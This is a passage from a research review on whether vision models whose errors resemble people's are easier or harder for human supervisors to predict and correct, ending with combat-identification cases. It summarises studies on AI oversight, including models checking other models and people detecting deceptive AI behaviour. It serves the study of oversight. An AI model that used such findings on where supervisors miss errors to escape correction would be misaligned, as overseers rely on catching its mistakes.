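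The researchers then added a penalty during training for differences between the network's map and the human one. This raised a vision transformer's score from 29% to 73% and its accuracy on ImageNet by 4 percentage points. The conflict between accuracy and human-like maps therefore came from how people had trained the networks. The conflict between accuracy and error consistency is partly mathematical, so better training cannot remove it entirely.

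Fel and colleagues asked 199 people whether pictures contained an animal when only some of the important parts were visible. As more of each picture became visible, the retrained transformer's accuracy rose in much the same way as people's, although the training had not aimed for this. But the study compared average accuracy across pictures and did not measure error consistency, so it cannot show whether the transformer and the people failed on the same pictures.

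### Training on what people find similar

A model might also make odd mistakes because it groups objects differently from people. One standard vision transformer represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, apparently because they shared a colour, texture or background. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) corrected this using human judgements of similarity.

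The judgements came from an odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and choose the one that differs most from the other two. The researchers adjusted a large image-and-text model to predict these choices. They then used it, instead of people, to label ten million new sets of three pictures, and trained other models to reproduce its judgements.

A test of the result used new choices from 473 people. When the three pictures showed very different things, the original models chose the same picture as most people 36% to 57% of the time. After training, this rose to 66% to 69%. Individual people matched the majority of the others 62% of the time, so these trained models too agreed with the majority more often than individuals did.

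The trained models also became unsure about more of the same cases as people. On these sets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose to about 0.5, from between −0.01 and 0.18. This could matter to supervisors, who might expect a machine to be less reliable on cases they find hard themselves. But people were judging similarity, and nobody has shown that the correlation would hold when they identify objects.

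Muttenthaler and colleagues did not report error consistency, and it can't be inferred from agreement on an odd-one-out task, because the task has no correct answer. All the models became more accurate on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that people recognise better than models do, which is weak evidence that their errors became more like people's. Fewer errors on pictures that people find easy would mean fewer errors that surprise them. However, the researchers warn that human judgement is flawed and that a perfect match with people may not always be desirable in a technical system.

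## Can people predict when a vision model will be wrong?

People can predict some of a vision model's errors, but no experiment described here shows that human-like errors are easier to predict. In one experiment, people could usually tell which of two photographs was harder for networks. In another, their predictions would have been more accurate if they had assumed that the machine was always right. People learn to predict a machine's failures most easily when the failures follow a simple rule, even if no person would fail in that way.

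### Similar errors and foreseeable errors

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images and gets all 100 of the snowy ones wrong and the rest right. A person also makes 100 errors, but snow doesn't affect their accuracy, so only ten of those errors are on snowy images. The error consistency between the two is 0, but anyone who knows that the classifier fails on snowy images can predict all of its errors without looking closely at the object.

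Suppose another classifier is wrong on exactly the same 100 images as the person, which gives a kappa of 1. This helps the person predict its errors only if they can tell which images they are getting wrong themselves. Say they feel unsure about 60 of those 100 images and 90 of the 900 they get right. If they expect the machine to fail whenever they feel unsure, they will foresee 60 of its errors and raise 90 false alarms. They will miss the other 40 errors because they don't realise that they are getting those images wrong themselves.

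Xu and colleagues did not test their claim that human-like errors make a model more predictable, but they point out that one person's mistakes predicted another person's answers better than they predicted any model's. However, the experimenters could use those mistakes to make predictions because they knew the right answers. A supervisor who misidentifies a vehicle doesn't know it's a mistake, so they can't use it in the same way.

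Supervisors who predict a model's errors from how hard they find an image also need time to look at it. Noticing that an image is hard may take nearly as long as identifying the object.

### Learning when a machine fails

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) describes a *mental model* as a simplified representation of the world that people use to process new information and make predictions. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied people's mental models of an AI system's *error boundary*, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.

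The researchers hired online workers to play a game in which objects of different shapes, sizes and colours pass along an assembly line. For each object, an AI system called Marvin recommended whether to label it defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. Workers could also press a button to get the right answer, which earned nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could not judge the objects themselves and had to learn when Marvin was wrong.

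Marvin's errors followed a rule too. It might fail on every small circle, for example. One worker learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then on small blue ones. By about round 45 the worker had worked out that colour didn't matter, and made few mistakes after that. Workers did worse when the rule had two parts (red squares or small circles, for example) and generally when the objects had more features to track.

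Randomness in Marvin's errors mattered even more. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on others, more workers made the right choice as the game went on. When it failed on 85% of those objects and 15% of the others, the share who chose correctly stayed near 50%. Accepting Marvin's advice on objects outside the rule would still have earned workers an average of 1 cent per object (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), but most never learned the pattern.

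The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who weren't trying, so the results may exaggerate how well people learn. The experiment also didn't test human-like errors, because the workers made no errors of their own to compare with Marvin's. It does show that two machines with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how easy they are to supervise.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a user study in which researchers planted faults in AI systems that controlled soldiers in a computer game. One system stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. No person would fail in that way, but players who understood the fault could better choose when to use the system. They could even prevent the failure by luring enemies out of that corner. The paper suggests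 that a simpler, more consistent system may sometimes make a better partner than a more capable one.

Real vision models rarely have such simple faults. Bansal and colleagues point out that errors can look random to a person when the machine uses information that the person doesn't have or doesn't notice. For example, two trucks might look identical to the supervisor, but a model that relied on faint texture might recognise only one of them.

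Human-likeness could help people predict when a model will be wrong. If the model relied on features that people notice, they could describe its failures in terms of what they see, and perhaps learn them as the workers learned about small circles. This argument depends on people and the model using similar features, and similar errors are only indirect evidence of that.

### Guessing what an image classifier will do

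People may start out expecting a classifier to see as they do. In *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, Mueller (2020) infers that people expect artificial intelligence to have the same nature as human intelligence, because classifiers' behaviour often strikes users as strange. If he is right, a classifier with human-like errors would match people's expectations from the start. But his paper is a commentary comparing research on human categorisation with how classifiers work, and it didn't test whether people could predict a classifier's errors.

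In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) showed nine people 149 pairs of ordinary ImageNet photographs and asked which photograph in each pair would be easier for a network to classify. Each pair had one photograph that thirteen networks all classified correctly and one that they all got wrong. People chose correctly 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 72% to 89%.

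Meding and colleagues conclude that the images people find difficult are, at least to some degree, also difficult for networks. However, seven of the nine people knew something about research on such networks, so they may have relied on that knowledge rather than on their own sense of difficulty.

Choosing between two photographs is also easier than judging one at a time, as a supervisor must. Under a standard model from signal detection theory, someone who is right 81% of the time when choosing between two photographs would catch about 65% of networks' errors when judging single photographs, if they also wrongly flagged 20% of the photographs that networks get right. If networks failed on one photograph in ten, only about a quarter of the flagged photographs would be real errors.

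Even this is probably optimistic, because the experiment left out the 37.5% of photographs on which the thirteen networks disagreed. When Meding and colleagues kept only photographs on which networks disagreed, the error consistency between many pairs of networks fell close to 0. A supervisor would need to know the particular model to predict its errors on photographs like these, since a general sense of what networks find hard can't be much use.

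Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 online workers to predict the answers of one classifier that decided whether a picture was related to baseball. Most of the pictures unrelated to baseball showed other sports. The workers saw three blocks of 20 pictures. For each picture, they gave their own label, predicted the classifier's, and then learned its answer. The classifier labeled 14 of the 20 pictures correctly in every block, so someone who always expected it to be right would score 14.

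From the second block onwards, one group saw each picture alongside the four pictures most similar to it according to the classifier's internal features, as an aid. The other group continued to see single pictures.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions out of 20, single pictures | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Correct predictions out of 20, similar pictures added after block 1 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
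| Workers' own accuracy, single pictures | about 98% | about 98% | about 98% |
| Workers' own accuracy, similar pictures added after block 1 | 98.9% | 92.4% | 93.4% |

With single pictures, workers never reached 14, even with feedback after every answer. In an earlier experiment, the same research group found that people did not learn to predict a classifier over several trials and tended to assume it shared aspects of their own vision.

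Predictions that score below 14 can still be useful. In the earlier example of a person and a classifier with the same 100 errors, the person predicted correctly on 870 images, fewer than the 900 they would get by always trusting the classifier, but they foresaw 60 of the 100 errors. At the rates in Bansal and colleagues' game, accepting every answer would earn $20, while checking the 150 images that seemed hard would earn $26. We can't tell from the averages that Glasgow and colleagues report how many of the classifier's errors people foresaw.

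The baseball classifier's errors on these pictures were also very unlike people's. People recognised about 98% of the pictures and the classifier 70%, so their error consistency was at most about 0.09. People had trouble predicting the classifier, which fits the claim that unhuman errors are hard to foresee. But the study had no human-like classifier for comparison, and the researchers deliberately chose pictures whose neighbours often belonged to the other category.

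Seeing similar pictures helped people predict the classifier but made them worse at recognising the pictures. Their recognition accuracy on one picture was 56%, compared with 99% for people who saw it alone. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the pictures as the classifier did. A supervisor who learned to predict a machine in this way might become less able to correct it.

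### Failures on easy questions

A machine could make more mistakes on tasks people find hard and still make surprising ones on tasks people find easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found this pattern in 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023. They tested the models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing, and rated each question by how likely people thought an average person was to fail it.

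The models generally made more errors on questions that people expected to be harder, so people's expectations of difficulty helped to predict those errors. But users could count on a right answer at almost no level of difficulty. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% correct on the easiest questions, after allowing for guessing in the science questions. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty, but overall it improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

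In a separate study, participants judged whether the models' answers were correct. They recognised which questions were hard but did not reject more of the answers to them, even though more of those answers were wrong. The main exceptions were easy additions and many anagrams, probably because their answers are quick to check. Predicting that a model is likely to fail therefore helps only if the person acts on that prediction.

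These models are now several generations old. Zhou and colleagues later collected similar failures from newer ones, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but those examples are anecdotal, and those newer models are no longer recent either.

People also predict what a machine will do from what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples across 79 tasks. In each, a person saw a language model get one question right or wrong and judged whether it would get another right. People generalised in consistent ways that a language-processing program could learn to predict, but the models' actual abilities did not follow the same pattern. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to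 give them.

People may be more likely to trust a better model in cases where it still fails. A supervisor who has watched a machine identify distant vehicles through haze might reasonably assume that it can identify a nearby one in clear light. That assumption would sometimes have been wrong for the networks that Ollikka and colleagues tested, which failed on unusual poses that people found easy when given enough time. However, Zhou's and Vafa's experiments both used text, and neither tested whether people generalise in the same way about vision models.

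### Other ways to make errors foreseeable

Practice with feedback worked well in Bansal and colleagues' game when the failures followed a simple rule, but it barely helped with the baseball classifier. A developer could spare supervisors some of that practice by telling them what testing has revealed. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes showing users *behaviour descriptions*, which state how a system performs on particular groups of cases, such as "often wrong in snow". The system's errors don't need to resemble people's for this to work, but the descriptions can only cover conditions that someone has tested.

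People's predictions can also go out of date when the machine changes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) considers how to update a system without making what users have learned about it obsolete. Suppose a supervisor knows exactly which 100 of 1,000 images a machine gets wrong, and corrects them all. An update fixes 90 of those errors but introduces 40 new ones, so the machine's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. The supervisor, still checking only the old 100 images, now misses 40 errors instead of none.

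Bansal and colleagues report that more accurate updates can make a team perform worse in this way. They recommend adding a penalty during training for new errors on cases that the previous version got right. Human-like errors might also help a model stay predictable across updates, because supervisors could still rely on their own sense of which cases are hard, but these experiments did not test that.

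A confidence score for each image could warn a supervisor about errors that follow no visible rule. The scores would need to be well calibrated, meaning that the machine is right on about 80% of the images for which it reports 80% confidence. Zhou and colleagues note that training language models on human feedback can damage calibration. Bansal and colleagues say that people also have trouble interpreting probabilities, but expect simple error boundaries to help with calibration because they are easier to generalise statistically. The forecasting experiments with photographs did not show people the classifier's confidence, so they don't show how much it would have helped.

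An overall accuracy figure is less useful for this purpose. A supervisor can use it to estimate how many of 1,000 images the model will get wrong, but not which ones.

### Human-like errors at the same accuracy

*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) varied how human-like a machine's errors were while keeping its accuracy fixed. The experiments had 901 participants and covered three tasks: judging from a photograph whether someone was over 21, predicting whether a defendant would commit another crime, and predicting whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again.

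The researchers first identified which of the 50 cases in each task people most often got wrong. They then made artificial decision aids by changing some of the correct answers. Human-like aids were wrong on the cases people found hardest, "anti human-like" aids on the cases people found easiest, and random aids on cases chosen by chance. In one version, every aid was right on 42 of the 50 cases (84%).

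Participants worked through 25 cases with feedback on their own answers and the aid's, then 25 without feedback. They rated the aids with more human-like errors as more predictable. They also rated them as more accurate, although the aids were equally accurate by design. That mistake is a good reason not to rely on their predictability ratings either. People may think better of an aid whose answers match their own, especially without feedback to show when both are wrong.

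The reported results cover what participants thought of the aids and how they used the advice, but not whether participants could predict an aid's errors before seeing its answer. In principle, the anti human-like aid was about as predictable as the human-like one, and only the random aid had no pattern to learn. A user could distrust the human-like aid when the answer seemed difficult and, after working out the pattern, distrust the anti human-like aid when the answer seemed obvious.

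None of these experiments therefore directly tests the claim by Xu and colleagues. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) reports that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors. A direct test would use image classifiers that have the same accuracy but differ in their error consistency with people. Before seeing a classifier's answer for each image, participants would predict whether it would be wrong.

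The classifiers being compared would also need to make equally regular errors. If human-like errors were easier to predict than random ones, the reason might only be that they follow a pattern. An experimenter would also need to record which images participants misidentified and how confident they were, because a human-like classifier's errors should be hardest to predict on images that people confidently get wrong.

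## Do shared errors make a machine's mistakes harder for a supervisor to catch?

Shared errors make a machine's mistakes harder to catch when the supervisor has to judge from the same picture, because the supervisor is more likely to be wrong too. They also make those mistakes easier to anticipate, but this helps mainly when the supervisor has another way to check the doubtful cases.

### The two-observer calculation

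Suppose a person and a machine each misidentify 200 of 1,000 images (20%). If their errors are unrelated, kappa is 0 and the person also misidentifies 20% of the 200 images the machine got wrong. Both are then wrong on 40 images, or 4% of the total. The person correctly identifies the other 160, which are 80% of the machine's errors.

Now suppose kappa is 0.4, close to the 0.43 that people reach with one another on the standard benchmark. In the copying model of Klein and colleagues, one observer then copies the other on 40% of the images. On the copied images, both are wrong 20% of the time. On the rest, both are wrong 4% of the time, as chance predicts:

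both wrong = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.104

Both are now wrong on 104 images, so the person is right on only 96 of the machine's 200 errors, or 48%.

With the same numbers, the machine's errors become easier to anticipate because they are concentrated on the images that the person gets wrong. The machine is wrong on 104 of those 200 images (52%), but on 96 of the 800 that the person gets right (12%). If kappa were 0, it would be wrong on 20% of each group.

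| Kappa | Both wrong | Machine's errors that the person gets right | Machine's error rate where the person is wrong | Machine's error rate where the person is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 64% | 36% | 16% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 48% | 52% | 12% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 32% | 68% | 8% |

When the observers are equally accurate, the gap between the last two columns equals kappa, so each increase of 0.1 in kappa widens it by 10 percentage points. If both are 80% accurate, the share of the machine's errors that the person gets right falls by 8 points with each such increase.

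Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give a formula that also covers unequal accuracies. If the person's error rate is h, the machine's is m, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

both wrong = hm + ρ√(h(1 − h)m(1 − m))

When the two accuracies are equal, ρ equals kappa, and the formula again gives 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.104. Guo and colleagues also argue that once ρ passes a threshold, no way of combining two observers' answers and confidence can beat the better observer. Their simple formula for the threshold is exact only near 50% accuracy, so it is a poor guide for observers who are right 80% of the time.

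### What the person has to know

Shared errors automatically make the machine's mistakes harder for a supervisor to catch, but they help the supervisor predict those mistakes only if the supervisor can sense which images are hard. Suppose the supervisor feels unsure about 100 of the 200 images they would get wrong and 80 of the 800 they would get right. If kappa is 0.4 and the supervisor's doubts are related to the machine's errors only through the supervisor's own errors, the machine is wrong on about 34% of the images that seem hard and 17% of the others. That gap is much smaller than the one between the images the supervisor would get wrong, where the machine errs on 52%, and those they would get right, where it errs on 12%. If the supervisor's doubts had nothing to do with their own errors, the machine would be wrong on 20% of both the images that seem hard and the others, but supervisor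 and machine would still both be wrong on 104 images.

A supervisor who expects an error may still be unable to correct it. The machine makes about 62 errors on the images that seem hard, and the supervisor would get 52 of those images wrong too. They could delay a decision or look for more information, but their own answer would rarely help.

A supervisor also won't necessarily catch a machine error on an image they would classify correctly themselves. With a kappa of 0, the supervisor and the machine give different answers on at least 320 images, including 160 where only the machine is wrong and 160 where only the supervisor is. A supervisor who always overruled the machine would therefore introduce as many errors as they removed. To do better than either alone, the supervisor needs some idea of who is more likely to be right on each image.

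Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. If there are only two possible labels, such as "hostile" and "not hostile", two observers who are both wrong must give the same answer. With a kappa of 0, they agree on 680 images and are wrong on 40 of those, or about 6%. With a kappa of 0.4, they agree on 808 and are wrong on 104, or 13%. A supervisor who treated the machine's answer as an independent second opinion would underestimate the risk that an agreed answer is wrong by more than half. With more labels, the two may make different mistakes on the same image, and the supervisor can then treat their disagreement as a warning.

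Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model what happens when people treat shared evidence as independent. Suppose a person is 80% accurate on a two-way choice, and the machine uses half of the person's clues and nothing else. If the person adds the machine's evidence to their own, they count those clues twice, and their accuracy falls to about 79% in this model. A machine with clues of its own could have improved the person's accuracy.

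The direct evidence for double-counting in that study is weak. Kong and colleagues fitted their model to 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from a language model. Participants gave the machine's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The overlap between their evidence and the machine's was too small to show clearly whether they allowed for it.

### Combining human and machine labels

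In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) tested how much people and vision models can gain from each other. They added four levels of noise to 1,200 photographs of the usual 16 categories, which gave 4,800 images. The 145 participants labelled 200 images each and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five convolutional networks labelled the same images, with different amounts of extra training on noisy pictures.

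A statistical model then combined the labels and confidence of two people, two networks, or one person and one network. The researchers called a mixed pair complementary only if it was more accurate than both a pair of people and a pair of networks, which is a stricter test than outperforming each partner alone. Mixed pairs often passed, sometimes even when one partner was clearly less accurate. Adding a less accurate network to a person could therefore help more than adding a second person.

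The model estimated how strongly the evidence behind two observers' answers was correlated. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. If two observers were each 80% accurate and chose between two labels, correlations of 0.4 and 0.7 would give kappas of about 0.23 and 0.46.

According to the formula that Steyvers and colleagues derive, if two observers each get 80% right on a two-way choice, the best possible combination of their evidence gets 88% right when the correlation is 0, 84% when it is 0.4, and 82% when it is 0.7. A machine that resembled a person as closely as another person does would therefore offer about half the gain of an ordinary network.

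They conclude that correlation is the main limit on complementarity, and that a machine's advice should be "as independent as possible from human judgment". They also point out that this conflicts with the aim of making models imitate human vision.

Confidence helped as well. On the noisiest images, mixed pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the statistical model used both observers' confidence and corrected for their typical confusions, compared with 63.6% when it used only their labels. People's accuracy varied with their stated confidence, so they had some sense of which images were hard.

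But the networks were all older, ImageNet-trained models, and nobody saw a network's answer before giving their own. The results show how much information two separate judgements contain. A supervisor who sees the machine's answer first may not make a separate judgement.

### When people see the machine's answer

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combined systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

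The combination did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than the better partner, by 0.23. The result depended on which partner was better:

| | Combination compared with the better partner |
|---|---|
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same procedure for different tasks. When identifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the machine 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were only 55% accurate, the machine 73% and the two together 69%.

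If the team in the bird experiment could succeed only when at least one partner would have been right alone, the partners were both wrong on at most 10% of the cases. The meta-analysis did not examine error overlap, so it can't show how much of the average loss came from shared errors rather than from poor decisions about whom to trust.

Practice might improve those decisions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same studies and found that most gave people little chance to learn in which cases the machine was reliable. Studies that told people whether their answers were right tended to report better results from combining person and machine. That comparison was between different studies, so feedback may not have caused the difference.

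Recent work with language models suggests that seeing a machine's answers can itself create shared errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 text items. The tasks included checking facts and spotting deceptive or unsafe behaviour by AI systems. The researchers took the most common answer among three people as the human answer.

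Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items and the language model Sonnet on 65.3%. On the items Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time. If the errors had been unrelated, we would expect 62.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%.

Other people saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument. They were right on only 20.6% of the items Sonnet got wrong, but they made up for this on the items it got right, so their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 61.7%. These figures imply that error consistency between people and Sonnet rose from about 0.39 to 0.61. A different form of help from another model, Gemini, had a similar effect. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design the comparison to establish cause and effect.

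If a supervisor adopts a machine's answers, the two may end up making the same errors, even if the machine's errors are very unlike those people make on their own. Measuring error consistency before deployment, with people who never see the machine's output, would miss this.

Across 260 combinations of dataset, observers and confidence measure, using confidence to choose between separate human and machine answers did slightly worse on average than the better partner alone, even with the best method for each combination. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a gain of only 0.4 percentage points over the machine alone on another set of text tasks. People were right and the machine wrong on only 8.9% of the items, and the machine's confidence was little help in identifying them.

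Evidence from medicine is somewhat more hopeful. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that when a language model failed to list the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of cases.

### Does agreement earn trust?

One argument for human-like errors is that people may ignore a machine that contradicts them too often. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) model this in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*. People in the model follow their own judgement when they are confident. When they are unsure, they are more likely to accept the machine's answer if it has agreed with them on the cases where they were confident.

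Suppose a person is confident on 700 of 1,000 images and right on 90% of those. On the other 300, the person is right half the time and the machine 80% of the time. The person keeps their own answer when confident. If the machine is always right on the 700, it contradicts the person on 10% of them, so the person accepts its advice only 90% of the time when unsure. The team makes 139 errors. If the machine instead copied the person's 70 confident mistakes, the person would always accept its advice when unsure, and the team would make 130 errors.

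Copying the mistakes helps here only because the model assumes confident people never change their minds. If the machine's disagreement led the person to correct even 10 of the 70 confident mistakes, the more accurate machine would be the better choice. A second opinion also matters most for a supervisor's confident mistakes, since nothing else prompts the supervisor to check them.

Amin and colleagues propose switching between two models, one that agrees with people where they are likely to be confident and one that is accurate where they are likely to be unsure. They report gains of up to 9% in team accuracy over a standard model, in an evaluation based on people's recorded accuracy and confidence. Such a system would still not correct the mistakes people make confidently.

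### Using a second machine as a check

A supervisor might use a second machine to check the first, but this too works only if the machines make different errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), a measure for comparing the errors of language models. CAPA uses the same formula as kappa but defines observed and chance agreement differently.

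Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer to a question, averaged over all questions. If one model gives "A" a probability of 0.9 and "B" 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, they agree with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that have the same average probability of being right as the pair being compared and spread their wrong answers evenly over the other options.

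Unlike error consistency, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. Suppose the observers in the example with a kappa of 0.4 each choose one of 16 labels, without giving probabilities. CAPA would be 0.46 if they always chose the same wrong label when both were wrong, and 0.17 if they never did. With only two labels and no probabilities, CAPA equals error consistency.

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar errors, even after the correction for accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

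Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of this result, because models that agreed on the true answer would all be marked wrong. The study also compared language models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether more capable models make more human-like errors. Later results from Shi and colleagues suggest that a person can still check a model better than another model can, because the correlation between errors was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini but only 0.41 for a person and a model.

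### Information that the machine lacks

Supervisors often have more than the machine's picture, such as another sensor, more time, or reports about who is in the area. None of the combined-judgement experiments described here tested an extra sensor, but the two-observer calculation shows how much one could matter.

Suppose a second sensor correctly identifies the object to the supervisor in half of all cases, whether or not the picture is hard. With a kappa of 0.4, the number of images that the machine and the supervisor both get wrong falls from 104 to 52, and the supervisor is right on 74% of the machine's errors instead of 48%. With a kappa of 0, that share rises from 80% to 90%. The sensor therefore halves the disadvantage of shared errors, from 32 percentage points to 16.

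The benefit is smaller if the sensor fails in the same conditions as the camera. If the sensor settled only 20% of the images that both observers get wrong, the supervisor would be right on 58% of the machine's errors. Reports about the area help in the same way, unless the machine has already used them, in which case a mistake in the reports could mislead both the machine and the supervisor.

More time can also limit shared errors. If a longer look lowered the person's error rate from 20% to 5%, they would make only 50 errors, so they would be right on at least 150 of the machine's 200 errors whatever the kappa. In the study by Ollikka and colleagues, the people who recognised nearly all the unusual poses had longer to look. In the text tasks, however, people who took much longer were not consistently more accurate.

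Shared errors can even help if the supervisor can use the extra sensor only on selected images. Suppose the person feels unsure about 180 of the 1,000 images, and the sensor settles every case they check. Checking those 180 images would reveal about 62 of the machine's errors if kappa is 0.4, but only 36 if kappa is 0, no more than checking 180 images at random.

The advantage disappears if the supervisor also has time to examine the other 820 images. With a kappa of 0.4, the machine would still be wrong on about 138 of them, and the person would also get 52 of those wrong. With a kappa of 0, the machine would be wrong on 164, but the person would get only 20 of those wrong. Human-like errors therefore help a supervisor who can check only a few cases by independent means, but a supervisor who can examine every case would miss fewer errors if the machine's mistakes differed from a person's.

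## What mistakes do people and machines make in combat identification?

In combat identification, people and machines can mistake one object for another, or recognise an object correctly but misjudge whose side it is on. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are among the best-documented identification errors by an automated system and its crew. The crews worked from radar tracks, not photographs, and in one case an important clue was the lack of a radio reply.

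### How the task differs from naming objects

The laboratory volunteers only had to name a truck. A soldier may have to decide whether the truck is hostile, and the picture may not show this. In *Combat Identification (15au)*, a report on a Canadian defence research project, Bryant (2009) notes that irregular opponents dress like civilians and may carry equipment like that of coalition partners. A person and a machine could both recognise a rifle correctly and still mistake the ally holding it for an enemy.

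Military systems therefore combine evidence from several sources, such as radar and intelligence reports. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) lists four problems with doing so. The evidence may be imprecise, and the sources may conflict. The evidence may also belong to a different object. For example, two aircraft may fly so close together that operators can no longer tell which of them an earlier identification referred to. Finally, the object may be something nobody included among the possibilities, whereas in the laboratory the right answer is always one of the 16 names.

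The volunteers' errors also all count the same, whereas in combat, firing on a friend and holding fire against an enemy have very different consequences. Suppose a commander considers it nine times as bad to fire on a friend as to spare an enemy. Firing is then better only if the target is more than 90% likely to be hostile. If the target may be about to destroy the commander's own unit, sparing it becomes much worse and the threshold falls. Two observers who think a target equally likely to be hostile may therefore disagree about firing.

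Hostile targets may also be rare, which makes error consistency easy to misread. Suppose 10 of 1,000 vehicles are hostile, and a person and a machine both call every vehicle harmless. Each is 99% accurate, and their error consistency is 1 because they miss the same ten vehicles, but neither has found any enemies. An evaluator would have to report missed enemies and false alarms separately to reveal this.

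Unlike blur and noise, an opponent can adapt to the observer. An opponent who learns that a machine misses tanks under a certain kind of netting can put that netting on every tank, so the machine's accuracy may fall below what was measured on a random sample of vehicles. Camouflage and decoys are also a reason to want a machine that errs differently from people. A decoy built to fool people would probably also fool a machine that relied on the same features, but it might not fool one that relied on other features. This inference rests on the laboratory studies of shape and texture, not on tests with real decoys, and an opponent could also design decoys to fool the machine.

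### What makes soldiers misidentify a target

The Canadian project studied how soldiers on foot and in light armoured vehicles identify the people they meet. The researchers describe identification as a gradual build-up of evidence. For example, a soldier who sees someone in uniform with a rifle becomes readier to treat them as hostile, but becomes less ready after recognising them as Afghan police. The soldier acts if this readiness passes a threshold, which depends partly on training, fatigue, fear and how the soldier understands the rules of engagement.

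To test this model, the researchers had 28 Canadian reservists patrol a simulated village in a modified computer game. Each reservist met 48 figures one at a time, decided whether each was a friend, a neutral or an enemy, and chose whether to engage. Some enemies had more, or more obvious, identifying features than others. Before some blocks of trials, the instructions included a warning of a general threat.

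The reservists detected enemies more accurately when the features were strong. The warning led them to report more enemies but did not significantly improve their detection of real ones. There was also weaker evidence that the warning made them mistake more friends and neutrals for enemies.

Soldiers' expectations make it harder to match a machine's errors to a person's. The volunteers in the error-consistency experiments had no reason to expect one category more than another, but soldiers do, and they might take the same figure for an enemy after a warning and for a neutral without one. A machine that made the same errors as the volunteers might therefore make different errors from a supervisor who expected an attack.

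In another experiment, Bryant and a colleague varied how reliably a figure's appearance or behaviour showed its side. When friends might have a conspicuous feature typical of enemies, participants shot more friends. When the features of enemies became uncertain, participants missed more enemies but did not shoot more friends. So unfamiliar allied equipment might lead to friendly fire, while an enemy who changed equipment might mainly escape notice.

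A computer game lacks much of the context of a real operation. The researchers also planned a field evaluation but cancelled it because they could not find a military exercise that allowed enough experimental control.

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry Friendly Fire Engagements*, a Virginia Tech thesis, describes a more realistic but smaller experiment. Twelve US military police fired live rounds at targets while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. Their rifles carried an identification aid that was either always right or right 60% of the time. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability significantly affected friendly fire, but neither significantly affected how many threats the soldiers missed.

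Distance also reduces detail. Through the same camera, a vehicle twice as far away covers a quarter as many pixels. A small marking that shows which side the vehicle belongs to can therefore disappear while the vehicle's outline is still clear enough to recognise. At that range, an observer might name the vehicle correctly but still have to guess its side.

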